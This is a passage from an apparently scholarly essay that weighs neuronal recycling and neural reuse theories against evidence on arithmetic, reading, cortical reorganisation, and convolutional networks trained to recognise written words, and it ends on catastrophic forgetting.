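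Amalric and Dehaene conclude that advanced mathematics and the number sense have common roots in a circuit outside language. The evidence against a basis in language is strong, but the connection with the number sense is less certain. A statement about topological groups usually contains no quantity to estimate, so the shared circuit might handle abstract relations in general. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the cognitive neuroscientist Daniel Ansari points out that the scans also can't show whether arithmetic lays the foundation for advanced mathematics or whether advanced mathematics changes how experts do arithmetic. He suggests teaching advanced concepts to non-mathematicians and tracking the changes.

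The mathematicians also had weaker responses to faces near the sites that responded to numbers. As with adult readers, scans made after training can't distinguish displacement from blocking, and the mathematicians may have differed from other people from the start.

Amalric and colleagues repeated the experiment with three blind mathematicians, one blind from birth and two who had lost their sight by about age 11. As a group they used much the same network as sighted mathematicians, so advanced mathematics doesn't need vision to develop in that network. The evidence is weakest for the man blind from birth, who judged only 44% of the advanced statements correctly. Mathematics also activated fewer areas in his brain, though these included the right intraparietal sulcus.

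The blind mathematicians also used parts of the occipital cortex, which normally handles vision. This seems to conflict with the idea that a new skill must use a circuit already suited to a similar job, because early visual cortex is not obviously suited to algebra. The man blind from birth showed this activity too, although he reported no imagery during the advanced statements, so mental imagery may not explain it. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that visual cortex deprived of input is a special case, but the result still suggests that mathematics can use a wider range of circuits than the hypothesis implies.

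### Is it a sense of number?

Núñez accepts that people and animals evolved an ability to judge quantity but denies that this is an ability for number. People understand that seven is exactly one more than six, combine it with other numbers, and refer to it with a symbol. An animal that can usually tell seven things from ten does none of this. Núñez calls the older ability "quantical" and reserves "numerical" for exact, symbolic number.

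He compares arithmetic with snowboarding. Snowboarding requires a sense of balance, which evolved, but nobody would call balance an evolved capacity for snowboarding or describe a baby's crawling as early snowboarding. He argues that arithmetic likewise requires the ability to judge quantity, but that this ability doesn't develop into arithmetic without culture.

Evidence from languages supports his view. In a survey of 189 Aboriginal Australian languages, 74% had no number word above three or four, and another 11% had none above five. When speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language, were shown between one and fifteen dots and named the quantity, their answers were consistent only for one and two. For large groups, they used expressions meaning "some" or "many". If exact number were part of human biology as language is, we would expect more languages to have words for it.

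The neuroscientist Nieder replied in *Number Faculty Is Rooted in Our Biological Heritage* that people could not learn number symbols without a brain predisposed to learn them. He argued that circuits for judging quantity took on a new use, citing Dehaene and Cohen's neuronal recycling hypothesis and Anderson's neural reuse. Núñez answered that "rooted" is too vague, because snowboarding is also rooted in biology. He added that people can pass cultural skills to friends or to their parents, whereas natural selection acts on genes, which people can't pass on this way.

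Much of this dispute is about the word "number". On the recycling hypothesis, as in Núñez's view, exact arithmetic is cultural, and the hypothesis requires only the older ability that he accepts. The remaining disagreement is over how much that ability contributes. The snowboarding comparison understates the contribution, because an ability that already includes rough addition is much closer to arithmetic than balance is to snowboarding. *Searching for the Critical p of Macphail's Null Hypothesis* notes that Mundurukú speakers can compare and add quantities far larger than any they can name. Núñez suggests that words like "some" and "many" might help them, but those words can't distinguish two groups that are both "many".

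The sense of quantity can hardly distinguish 87 from 88, so children can't learn from it that 88 comes right after 87. They probably learn this from counting, and Núñez points out that they take years after learning to count to understand that every number has a successor.

### Different codes for digits and dots

Digits and quantities often produce different patterns of brain activity, though the patterns should be similar if digits took over the circuit for quantity. In *Symbols Are Special*, Sokolowski, Hawes and colleagues (2021) scanned 45 adults using adaptation, a method in which researchers repeat a stimulus until the brain's response fades, then change it and measure how far the response recovers. The activity for digits and the activity for quantities largely differed in both location and pattern. Activity for quantities had more in common with activity for physical size, and both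 involved the right intraparietal sulcus.

The 2018 recordings by Kutter and colleagues support the same conclusion at the level of single neurons. Only 3% of the neurons were tuned to digits, and only six neurons, about 1%, were tuned to both digits and dots. That was about twice as many as expected by chance, and four of the six responded most to the same number in both forms. The digit neurons were also more sharply tuned. Their firing dropped steeply for any number other than the one that excited them most, and fell only slightly further for more distant numbers. A decoder identified the number of dots correctly 66% of the time and the digit 39% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

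The University of Tübingen's *Nerve cells in the human brain can count* stresses that digit neurons still respond a little to neighbouring digits, and takes this as a sign that digits carry a sense of quantity. But the effect was mild and there were few such neurons, so the separation between digits and dots is better supported.

Other studies found more overlap between the processing of numerals and quantities. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024) found neurons that signal zero both as an empty set and as a numeral. Cai, Hofstetter and Dumoulin (2023), in *Nonsymbolic Numerosity Maps at the Occipitotemporal Cortex Respond to Symbolic Numbers*, scanned seven people at 7 tesla and found that digits activate some of the cortex that contains maps of dot quantities. The review *Developmental brain dynamics of numerical and arithmetic abilities* reports both shared and distinct regions. A shared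 region can contain separate neurons for numerals and quantities, so overlap between regions doesn't contradict the evidence for different codes.

The best defence of the recycling hypothesis is that it should be tested in children rather than adults, because children might learn the meanings of small digits by linking them to quantities, then develop a more precise code as they practise exact arithmetic. Training animals can show how such links begin. *Learning by Numbers in the Primate Cortex* (Jones, 2007) describes how Ilka Diester and Nieder taught two macaques to match digits with groups of dots. Many neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex came to respond to both a digit and the matching number of dots, but few parietal neurons did. The first links between symbols and quantities may therefore form in the frontal lobes, which makes it harder to argue that digits simply take over the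 parietal circuit.

### Does a better number sense help with school mathematics?

If arithmetic grows out of the number sense, we might expect children who judge quantities more precisely to do better at mathematics, and they do, but only slightly. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michael Schneider and colleagues, covering more than 17,000 people, found an average correlation of 0.24 between mathematical competence and skill at comparing groups of dots. Squaring this gives 0.06, so differences in the number sense account for about 6% of the variation in mathematical competence. The correlation for comparing digits was somewhat higher, at 0.30.

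The modest correlation may not mean that the number sense improves arithmetic. Education seems to strengthen people's attention to number, so some of the influence probably runs the other way. Many dot-comparison tests also require children to ignore misleading cues such as the size of the dots, and children who are good at that may do well at school for reasons unrelated to their number sense.

Training studies are a better test of cause and effect. Joonkoo Park and Elizabeth Brannon reported in 2013 that adults who practised adding and subtracting groups of dots became better at ordinary arithmetic. In 2021 Emily Szkudlarek, Park and Brannon failed to replicate the benefit. A critical review by Dénes Szűcs and Timothy Myers in 2017 had already found no conclusive evidence that such training improves arithmetic. *Math on cortex* concludes that simple tasks such as comparing numbers have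 a limited causal role in learning mathematics.

These results don't refute recycling. A circuit might be necessary for a skill even if small differences in its precision have little effect, just as people with slightly blurred vision can learn to read. Once children can count, they can work out that 7 + 8 is 15 even if they estimate quantities only roughly. But this would mean that the older ability imposes few limits on the new one, whereas Dehaene and Cohen also claim that such limits exist and last.

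### How the case compares with reading

Arithmetic supports the claim about evolved maps better than reading does, because the ability to judge quantity exists in newborns and many animals, while the older function of the word patch is uncertain. Arithmetic also supports the claim about a neuronal niche reasonably well, since calculation reliably depends on parietal regions that respond to quantity. The fit is loose, though, because those regions have many other functions and the visual cortex of blind people can apparently also be involved in calculation.

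The evidence that arithmetic takes over the older circuit is weaker than the evidence for reading. Researchers have scanned the same children before and after they learned to read and watched the word patch appear. They have not shown as clearly that tissue that responds to dots comes to respond to digits, and the separate codes for dots and digits in adults suggest that much of it may never do so. Arithmetic also lacks an inherited error as convincing as mirror confusion in reading. The best candidate is that people are slower to compare digits that are close in value, but ordinary associations might explain this.

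I therefore think arithmetic is good evidence that a cultural skill can build on an evolved ability, but not that it converts the old circuit to a new use. Approximate arithmetic, such as guessing whether a bill is too high, probably relies heavily on the number sense. Exact arithmetic seems to combine the number sense with counting, language, memory and spatial attention, so it may be a mistake to look for a single older function behind arithmetic.

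## Neural reuse as a general theory of the brain

In his theory of neural reuse, Michael Anderson argues that the brain builds most of its abilities, ancient and recent, by combining circuits that also do other jobs. It would then be normal for a skill to draw on several older abilities, as exact arithmetic seems to. Reading and arithmetic would be late examples of a very old process.

### Old parts, new combinations

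Anderson first set out the idea in 2007 as the massive redeployment hypothesis, and expanded it in *Neural reuse* (2010). His premise is that evolution can often reuse an existing circuit more easily than build a new one. If so, a typical brain region should serve many kinds of task, and older regions should serve more kinds than newer ones because they have been available for longer. Recently evolved abilities should also use more widely scattered regions than older abilities do, because the brain already had many useful circuits when they evolved, and those circuits need not be next to each other.

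If the brain grew a dedicated circuit for each ability, the regions supporting each ability would be closer together than they are, because long connections use more energy.

Anderson explains how one circuit can serve both movement and language by distinguishing the circuit's working from its uses. Its working is the low-level operation it performs, and its uses are the abilities that operation contributes to. Similarly, one sorting procedure can order either numbers or letters. On this view, seeing and speaking share many circuits and differ mostly in which circuits act together.

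### Counting activations

Anderson tested his predictions on a database of published fMRI experiments. Each experiment had measured brain activity in healthy adults during a task and subtracted their activity during a control task. The subtraction should remove activity common to both tasks, such as that involved in looking at a screen.

He used 1,469 experiments, each from only one of eleven domains: performing, inhibiting or watching actions, vision, hearing, attention, emotion, language, mathematics, memory and reasoning. When he divided the cortex into 66 large regions, the average region was active in 9.1 domains. When he divided it into 998 small regions, 968 showed some activity. Of these, 889 (92%) were active in at least two domains, and the average was 4.3. Even among the 196 small regions that were never active in perception or action tasks, 143 were active in more than one domain.

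These counts are good evidence that few regions belong to a single domain, but they exaggerate how evenly regions contribute to different domains. A single activation in one experiment adds a whole domain to a region's count, so stray results inflate it. The analysis included 10,701 activations, or about 11 for each active small region. If 11 activations fell at random among eleven equally common domains, they would cover 11 × (1 − (10/11)¹¹) ≈ 7.1 domains on average. The actual average of 4.3 suggests some specialisation, although the domains were not equally common, which would also lower the expected number.

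The evidence about age is weaker. Researchers disagree about which parts of the cortex are oldest, so Anderson assumed that regions at the back are older than regions at the front, which he admits is an oversimplification. In one collection of experiments, regions nearer the front tended to be activated by fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.41. In the larger database, the correlation between position and the number of domains was −0.31. Position therefore accounts for about 17% of the variation in the first case and 10% in the second.

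Anderson points out that a traditional theory would predict the opposite, with the visual areas at the back among the most specialised. But most scanner experiments use visual stimuli, so imperfect control tasks could leave visual activity in the results for every domain. In a commentary on his article, Daniela Aisenberg and Avishai Henik also object that the prefrontal cortex, a newer region, performs more functions than older areas. They attribute this to its many connections.

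Anderson compared how widely scattered the brain regions used in eight domains were. Language used the most scattered regions, followed by reasoning, memory, emotion, mental imagery, visual perception, action and attention. Only seven of the 28 pairs of domains differed significantly, and all seven included language or attention. Language's position fits the theory. Emotion fits less well, because it is presumably far older than language, yet its regions were significantly more scattered than those for attention and not significantly less scattered than those for language.

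### What changed in *After Phrenology*

The 2007 hypothesis was about evolution. Anderson's book *After Phrenology* (2014) gave more weight to changes within one brain and to temporary partnerships between circuits. *Précis of After Phrenology* (Anderson, 2015) defines neural reuse as a form of neuroplasticity in which elements that developed for one purpose acquire several uses. Each element belongs to many overlapping coalitions and works with different others at different times.

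The book also recommends describing brain function in a "multidimensional manner", which addresses one fault of simple counts. Suppose one region has 50 reported activations in language and one in mathematics, while another has 25 in each. A simple count of domains would be two for both regions, even though only the second divides its activations evenly. Shannon's entropy, H = −Σpᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of activations in domain i, is about 0.14 for the first region and 1 for the second.

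Such a profile describes a region more accurately than a label like "language area", but it is only a description, and every region has one. The predictions about age and scatter could turn out to be false, but it is much harder to imagine a scan that would contradict the claim that regions form overlapping coalitions.

### Recycling, exploitation and shared circuits

Neuronal recycling explains how people acquire recent cultural skills, whereas massive redeployment mainly explains how evolution arranged the brain's circuits. In recycling, experience alters a circuit until it suits the new skill, which may disturb the circuit's earlier function. In redeployment, a circuit can keep working the same way and start working with other circuits, so its earlier function usually survives.

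Tessa Dekker and Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued that if a circuit's workings never change, as Anderson claims, learning to read should never harm another ability that depends on the same circuit. The research on children gives Anderson some support, since responses to faces and tools mostly survive. Responses to limbs decline, which would count against fixed workings if reading caused the decline, but that is uncertain. The growth of a patch tuned to words also suggests that local tissue changes. Anderson could reply that only the tuning changed and the underlying analysis of shapes did not, but he would then need to specify that analysis precisely enough to test.

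Two other theories of reuse start from perception and movement. The neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese, partly in work with the linguist George Lakoff, proposed the neural exploitation hypothesis. They argue that to understand the sentence "He grasped the cup", a person has to imagine grasping, which reactivates circuits for doing it. The same process could extend to metaphors such as grasping an opportunity. Anderson cites a supporting finding that hearing the words "lick", "pick" and "kick" activates successively higher parts of the motor cortex.

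Neural exploitation explains how a concept might get its meaning from experience, but much reuse doesn't seem to work that way. In one study, electrical stimulation of a site in the left angular gyrus disrupted both calculation and people's awareness of their fingers. In another, magnetic pulses over the same region disrupted finger awareness and the ability to compare numbers. The meaning of "seven" doesn't involve fingers, so Anderson suggests that a circuit for keeping track of fingers provides something else that arithmetic needs, perhaps a way of storing items in order.

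The philosopher Susan Hurley's shared circuits model describes control in five layers. The first is a feedback loop, like a thermostat's, that compares the result of a movement with its target and corrects the difference. The second predicts the result before the slower feedback arrives. In the third, the same loops respond to other people's actions, while inhibition stops the observer from copying them. The fourth monitors that inhibition, which helps to separate self from other, and the fifth runs the system on imaginary situations. Reusing the loops this way is hard to explain, because a loop for moving an arm uses muscle commands and sensations, and watching someone else reach for a banana supplies neither. Anderson considers adding circuits to translate between the two kinds of data, but finds it unclear how they would work in every layer. He concludes that, in at least some cases, the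 same circuit can probably take in different kinds of data without translation and still produce something useful.

| Theory | When the new use arises | What the brain reuses | What happens to the old use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive redeployment | Mainly during evolution | Circuits with fixed workings, in new combinations | It usually survives |
| Neuronal recycling | Within one lifetime | A circuit close to what a cultural skill requires | It may compete with the skill, and its limits carry over |
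| Neural exploitation | Left open | Circuits for perception and movement | It survives and gives concepts their meaning |
| Shared circuits | Left open | Loops that control movement | It survives, and the same loops help to predict other people |

### Does a shared region mean a shared circuit?

Anderson's small regions each covered about 1.5 square centimetres of cortex, and he assigned each activation to the nearest region if that region's centre was within 13 millimetres. Word-selective patches are typically less than 10 millimetres across, so one of his regions could contain a word patch and a face patch with no neurons in common. The experiments also involved different people, whose patches are in slightly different places.

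Anderson correctly replies that overlap remains common even with nearly 1,000 regions, but the average number of domains per region fell from nine to four when the regions became smaller. Part of this fall is automatic, since a smaller region collects fewer activations. These data don't show how much further the number would fall at the scale of single patches. Recordings from number neurons suggest that it could fall further, since only about 1% of the neurons were tuned to both digits and dots.

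Interference between tasks is a more direct sign of a shared circuit. In one experiment, people judged whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from the body. They were slower when the required movement was opposite to the direction described in the sentence, even for an abstract transfer such as "he sold his house to you". Anderson takes this as evidence that language and movement share at least one component. The component could be a circuit for controlling the hand or a later stage at which people choose between two responses. Brain stimulation can help distinguish these possibilities, but current and magnetic pulses also spread to neighbouring tissue.

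Even when several tasks truly share a circuit, it may not have acquired a second function. The philosopher Maria Brincker argues that the tasks might all use the same function. Mathematics, reasoning and language tasks all require people to hold information in mind, so a circuit that does this would be active in all three. She adds that a primitive circuit may have served perception, memory and emotion from the start, in which case it was not reused later. Anderson can accept much of this, since he proposes that a circuit performs one basic operation that has many uses. But he also makes the historical claim that these uses arrived one after another, which scans of adults cannot test.

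### Modules with shared parts

Anderson concludes that the brain has no anatomical modules, meaning small, separate pieces of tissue that are each dedicated to one mental function. The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts widespread reuse but still describes the mind as a set of modules, like a hi-fi system whose speakers can be replaced without affecting the tape deck. Anderson answers that a brain with so many shared parts is more like a boom-box, in which a new chip for the radio might change how the tape player works.

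Coltheart has defended anatomical modules as a basic assumption of research on brain damage. Cases like pure alexia make the assumption attractive. Anderson replies that simulated networks without modules can also lose one ability and keep others, and that most patients have several problems. Both points are correct, but they don't show that every region is equally versatile. Stimulating the word area in an epilepsy patient disrupted her reading but not her ability to name objects, which suggests that some patches are much more specialised than the average region in Anderson's database.

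Network science offers a definition of modules that fits better with reuse. Researchers represent brain regions as points and the connections between them as links, then look for groups with unusually dense links. A common measure of how well a division succeeds is

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δᵢⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between regions i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of region i's links, and m is the total strength of all links in the network. The term δᵢⱼ is 1 if the two regions are in the same group and 0 otherwise. Q is high when groups contain more links than chance would produce.

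Stanley and De Brigard (2016), in *Modularity in network neuroscience and neural reuse*, argue that these methods can identify specialised subsystems without contradicting Anderson's theory. They seem to be right, because the methods group regions that are currently working together, and a region can join another group during a different task. However, such a group is not a module in the sense that Carruthers needs, because changing one of its regions could affect every other group that region joins. The two sides can therefore agree about the brain's network and still disagree about whether the mind has parts that can be modified separately.

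### A principle or a coincidence?

Anderson calls reuse a fundamental organisational principle of the brain. *Reuse in the brain and elsewhere* (2010), another commentary, objects that reuse also occurs in chemistry, genetics, physics and linguistics, and may have different causes in each. Its main example is speech. Languages reuse the same sounds in many words, but this could result from the particular ways people produce, perceive and learn speech, without any general tendency towards reuse. The commentary recommends treating cases of neural reuse as a "fortuitous set of converging phenomena".

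Anderson also discusses speech sounds, but traces them to the control of movement. When researchers stimulated the mouth area of a monkey's motor cortex, the lips and tongue often moved to the same final posture, wherever they started. A system organised around postures would suit speech, since each speech sound depends on a posture of the mouth. This is a plausible history of one ability, but to establish a general principle Anderson needs to support the predictions that follow from evolution's tendency to reuse old parts, and his evidence for those is modest.

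The theory also lacks a mechanism for switching between coalitions. If the same circuits form one coalition for speaking and another for reaching, the brain must switch between them within a fraction of a second, far faster than evolution or most learning can alter connections. Anderson acknowledges that neither massive redeployment nor recycling has a working model of this. Francesco Donnarumma and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism. An ordinary artificial unit multiplies each incoming signal x by a fixed weight w. In their design, w is also an incoming signal, and a small subnetwork computes the product w·x, so w can change from moment to moment while every connection stays fixed. One part of a network could then change what another part does without learning. This shows that rapid switching is possible, but not that brains do it this way.

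### Takeovers that may not be takeovers

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) dispute reports that brain regions take on new functions after an injury. Such reports seem to support the view that the cortex is very flexible. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Our brains are not able to rewire themselves* (2023), Makin and Krakauer examine ten influential studies and argue that the changes use capacities present since birth. They count a region as reorganised only if it gains a new input or output and performs a computation that it does not perform in a normal brain, and if the change affects behaviour.

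The ferrets whose auditory cortex received signals from the eyes come closest to meeting this standard. This cortex developed a map of line orientations much like the one in normal visual cortex. Trained ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to detect light, and largely lost this ability when researchers destroyed the rewired cortex. Makin and Krakauer reply that detecting a signal is a general operation that both kinds of sensory cortex perform. They are right that the task did not require the orientation map, but the ferrets may still have been able to use it, so the experiment doesn't rule out a new computation.

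Deaf cats provide better support for their view. Researchers cooled part of the auditory cortex in three cats that had been deaf since their first days. Hearing cats use this area to locate sounds. Cooling it on one side left the deaf cats almost unable to locate things by sight on the opposite side, but hearing cats could still do so. The area apparently still served to locate things, but through a different sense. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on the deaf cats' vision, and cooling a visual area removed the ability in both deaf and hearing cats.

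Makin and Krakauer make a similar argument about blindness. Sighted people who learn Braille also activate the visual word form area when they read by touch, so the area's response to Braille does not depend on being blind. They find no decisive evidence that the primary visual cortex of blind people performs language or mathematics. Weaker inhibition could raise activity in this cortex without giving it a new function. The occipital activity in blind mathematicians is therefore a weaker objection to recycling, because it may not contribute to their calculations.

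Makin and Krakauer's argument supports Dehaene and Cohen's claim that a new skill needs brain tissue already suited to it. By their standard, learning to read might not count as reorganisation. The patch of cortex that will come to respond to words already receives visual signals, responds weakly to some objects and has links to language areas, so learning to read may mainly strengthen what is there. The argument also fits Anderson's idea that a brain region's "working", the basic operation it performs, stays the same when its uses change. But Makin and Krakauer are suspicious of theories that spread functions widely across the brain, because they think such theories understate how specialised the cortex is.

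Explanations based on hidden capacities risk circular reasoning, since a researcher can attribute one to any region that takes on a new task. A hidden capacity is only a guess until researchers find a precursor of it in ordinary brains. They have found, for example, neurons that respond to visual stimuli in a higher auditory area of hearing cats, and information about sounds in the visual cortex of sighted people.

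### Broca's area

Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is one of Anderson's main examples. Researchers long regarded it as a centre for language, but it is also active when people prepare movements, put actions in sequence, recognise or imitate what others do, and listen to music.

Some of this overlap comes from treating neighbouring circuits as one. Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher mapped Broca's area separately in each person for *Language-selective and domain-general regions lie side by side within Broca's area* (2012). They found parts that responded strongly to sentences but hardly at all to demanding tasks such as arithmetic, next to parts that responded to many kinds of demanding task. Brianna Pritchett and colleagues reported in 2018 that the brain's language regions also respond only weakly when people watch or imitate actions. Anderson's theory may therefore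 describe the versatile parts of Broca's area well but the language parts badly. A large region containing both would still appear in his counts as a single, heavily reused region.

When a brain part does serve many tasks, researchers next have to identify its working, the operation it performs in all of them. Christian Fiebach and Ricarda Schubotz proposed that Broca's area detects regular, rule-based patterns in events that unfold over time, such as sentences, melodies and sequences of actions. Bergeron notes that macaques have a counterpart of Broca's area but no language, so researchers could check whether that counterpart handles sequences of actions in the same way. The proposal is still very broad, because nearly everything people do has some regular order. To test it, researchers would need a task with equally complex patterns laid out in space instead of time, which should not engage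 Broca's area in the same way if the proposal is right.

Even if the area performs the same working in all its uses, that would not show which use came first. Ralph-Axel Müller and Snigdha Basho suggest that the area already had functions in perception and movement that language required. Anderson finds this reasonable, but adds that music may have come later and used features that the area acquired for language. Activity in living adults is compatible with either order.

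Broca's area also has a counterpart in the right hemisphere, which appears to take over language in some children who have a left-hemisphere stroke around the time of birth. Makin and Krakauer point out that this counterpart is usually active during language in healthy people, though less than Broca's area itself. Damage to the right hemisphere at that age can impair language development too. The children's brains therefore seem to strengthen a region that already contributed to language. Adults who lose language after a left-hemisphere stroke sometimes show the same shift, but they recover much less.

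## Artificial networks that learn to read and count

Researchers can switch off the word-recognizing units in an artificial network to see which abilities are lost, an experiment they can't do on a child's word patch. To simulate recycling, they first train the network on photographs, which stand in for everything that shaped the visual cortex before school, and then keep training it on pictures of words. The first stage is needed because a network that starts from random weights has no older skill to recycle. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) makes this point about language models that learn spelling from scratch.

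### Wiring a place for words

In *Emergence of a compositional neural code for written words*, Hannagan, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional network to recognise objects and scenes, then 1,000 written words in varying positions, sizes, fonts and cases. Each unit in such a network receives signals from a small part of the image, and units in different places share the same weights, so the network can detect the same shape anywhere in the image. A small group of units came to respond selectively to words. Removing them specifically impaired reading, roughly as in a patient with pure alexia.

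The researchers also varied the wiring. In one version, every unit in the layer before the output connected to every output. In the other, only some of those units connected to the word outputs, imitating a patch of cortex with existing links to the language areas. The second version reproduced the properties of the VWFA better. CEA's *Minimal computational models accounting for emergence of a specific region* (2021) presents this comparison as a test of the biased connectivity hypothesis, the idea that existing connections to the language areas determine where the word patch forms.

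This network is a test of whether biased wiring is enough to make units specialise in words. A unit with no route to the word outputs can't help to name a word, so training is unlikely to tune it to words. The design therefore partly determines where the word units appear. But biased wiring isn't necessary for specialisation, because a later network from the same laboratory had full connections and still developed word units.

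Other researchers have repeated the removal test on different networks. *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that removing units selective for word forms from models that handle both images and text selectively impaired reading, while removing random units did not. This control is important because removing enough units of any kind will damage some ability. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a network that learned only to tell one image from another, without category labels, but still developed units selective for faces and for scenes. Silencing each group produced a different set of recognition errors.

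### From photographs to French words

*Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* (Agrawal and Dehaene, 2024) examined a recycled network in more detail. The network was CORnet-Z, a small convolutional network whose layers are named after stages of the primate visual system: V1, V2, V4 and IT (inferior temporal cortex). A final layer averages IT's output over the whole image.

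Agrawal and Dehaene first trained the network on about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories, going through the full set 50 times. They call the network at this stage "illiterate". They then added 1,000 new outputs, one for each word, and retrained the whole network for another 30 rounds on the same photographs plus 1.3 million pictures of words, with 1,300 versions of each word. The test pictures used three fonts that were not in the training pictures. For comparison, they trained illiterate networks for equally long on photographs alone.

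Before it trained on words, the network named 36.8% of new photographs correctly on its first guess, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Afterwards it named 36.4% correctly, a fall no larger than the variation between networks. Its accuracy on French words was 88.2%, and networks trained on other languages scored between 87.5% for English and 95.5% for Telugu, a language of southern India. Words were easier than photographs because they appeared on a plain background.

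Agrawal and Dehaene then looked for script-selective units in the averaging layer. They used a criterion similar to the one in brain imaging, counting a unit as selective if its response to words exceeded its response to faces, houses, bodies and tools by three standard deviations. Illiterate networks had 4.2 such units on average, and literate ones had 40 to 100, or roughly 8% to 20% of the layer. Most of them preferred the script the network had learned. Some also responded to unfamiliar scripts that resembled it, so the English network had more units for Malayalam, which has rounded characters, than for Chinese.

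Networks trained on two languages resembled bilingual readers. In an English-French network, nearly all the French word units also responded to English. In an English-Chinese network, 75% of the Chinese units responded to English and 84% of the English units responded to Chinese. This smaller overlap is consistent with the extra patches for Chinese that Zhan and colleagues found in bilinguals.

Like the growth of the word response in children, these counts do not distinguish between displacement, blocking, overlay and uncommitted cortex. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to compare each unit's response to faces or tools before and after training, which is easy to do in a network.

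### How much has to change?

The network may not have needed much retuning. The conference abstract *Unveiling the origin of the word-specific area with the object space model* reports that networks trained only on objects can already discriminate words to a considerable degree. It also reports that objects resembling words, as measured in such a network, produce stronger responses in the human VWFA, and that a related effect appears in macaques that have never learned to read. The recycling hypothesis needs this kind of advance measurement of closeness.

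*General object-based features account for letter perception* also suggests a rival account, predicting that the features used to recognise objects in general will explain how the VWFA represents letters both before and after a person learns them. On this account, learning to read changes which signals the rest of the brain takes from the VWFA, while the VWFA's own tuning to shapes stays much the same. That would be closer to Anderson's redeployment, in which a circuit keeps doing the same operation but is put to a new use, than to recycling.

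Agrawal and Dehaene's results favour some retuning. From V4 onwards, pairs of letters produced more distinct patterns of activity in the literate network than in the illiterate one, and the difference was greater for the script the network had learned. But they let training alter every layer. A useful control would freeze all the weights except those leading to the word outputs. If that network read nearly as well, the retuning would accompany learning but not be necessary for it.

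### How a unit finds a letter's place

A reader has to tell FORM from FROM wherever the word falls on the page. To do this, a network needs something that responds to R as the second letter of the word. A unit that detects an R anywhere would respond to both words, and a unit that detects an R at one spot in the image would miss it when the word moved.

To find out how the network does this, Agrawal and Dehaene identified the letters that produced the strongest and weakest responses in each word-selective unit of the French network, say o and x. They then presented strings such as oxxx and xoxx at five positions in the image. A unit tied to a spot in the image responds whenever the o lands there, while a unit that codes order responds to the o only at a particular place in the string. Units that code order were much more common in the later layers.

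| Layer | Share of all units that prefer words | Of those, tied to a spot in the image | Of those, tied to a place in the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.02% | 100% | 0% |
| V2 | 0.6% | 46.5% | 7.8% |
| V4 | 1.76% | 56% | 11.8% |
| IT | 3.61% | 20.8% | 37.3% |
| Averaging layer | 13.6% | 3.4% | 83.1% |

The remaining units either responded to their letter anywhere within their field of view or showed a mixture of patterns.

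V2 units receive signals from only a small part of the image, so it is odd that any of them seemed to encode a letter's place in a word. A second test put blanks between the letters, as in "x o x". Units in V2 and V4 that had seemed to detect a first letter now responded to the same letter in the middle of the string if there was a blank to its left, which showed that they were detecting a letter next to a space. Agrawal and Dehaene named these units space bigrams, a bigram being a pair of characters. Units in IT and the averaging layer, however, still responded according to the letter's place in the word despite the extra blanks.

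One IT unit responded most to G at the start of a word. It received input from V4 units that detected G over a wide area and from others that responded to several round letters, including O, but only to the right of a blank. An initial G excited both groups. Inhibition from V4 units with other preferences made the IT unit more selective. Units for middle letters were inhibited by space bigrams, which detect letters next to a blank, so their response was suppressed when the letter was at either end of the word.

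The network's resulting code is precise at the edges of a word and vaguer in the middle. People likewise notice a misplaced first or last letter more readily than two swapped letters in the middle. The match is encouraging because the researchers trained the network only to name words, not to imitate human mistakes.

It is uncertain whether the brain uses this code. In *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons* (2026), Lakretz, Friedmann and colleagues recorded more than 1,000 neurons in 21 patients who were reading and listening to sentences. They found neurons on the underside of the brain that were sensitive to letters, but still describe the code in the VWFA as disputed. The journal's assessment called the evidence for the paper's main claims incomplete, partly because the analysis did not establish how many neurons encode each feature. In a 2025 conference talk,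 *Distilling the neural code of invariant visual word recognition*, Agrawal compared the model with recordings from macaques trained on letter strings. Most of the coding there was tied to position on the retina, but some neurons coded a letter's place in the string. The monkeys' cortex thus looked more like the middle of the network than its last layer, but the monkeys had only modest training on strings and were not fluent readers.

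### Why the old skill survived

Agrawal and Dehaene's network lost almost none of its skill with photographs, but every round of word training also included the full set of them. Without the photographs, the network would probably have lost much more of that skill, because artificial networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of an old skill during training on a new one.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). They taught a small network sums that add one, such as 4 + 1, and then sums that add two. As it learned the second set, it forgot nearly all of the first, which children do not normally do.

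An example with two weights, w and u, shows why training a network on words can increase its error on photographs. Suppose the error on photographs is (w − 1)² and the error on words is (w + u − 3)². After training on photographs, w is 1 and u is 0, so the photograph error is 0 and the word error is 4. Both errors would be zero with w at 1 and u at 2, but training on words alone doesn't reach that solution. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until w is 2 and u is 1. The word error is then zero, but the photograph error has risen from 0 to 1 because nothing in the word task penalised the change to w.

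With photographs mixed in, any rise in w increases the photograph error, so gradient descent pushes w back towards 1 while u continues to 2. Both errors end at zero. Mixing old and new examples is called interleaving. The network had spare capacity in both cases, so capacity alone did not protect the old skill.

A network like Agrawal and Dehaene's would have an additional problem at its outputs. The usual training rule for naming images raises the correct output for each example and lowers all the others. If every example is a word, training only lowers the 1,000 photograph outputs, and the network soon stops choosing them. The earlier layers could still keep much of their tuning to objects, so a collapse in accuracy doesn't show how much the network has lost. Retraining only the photograph outputs, with the earlier layers frozen, would give a better estimate.

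James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no old examples, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). They add a penalty to the new task's error:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

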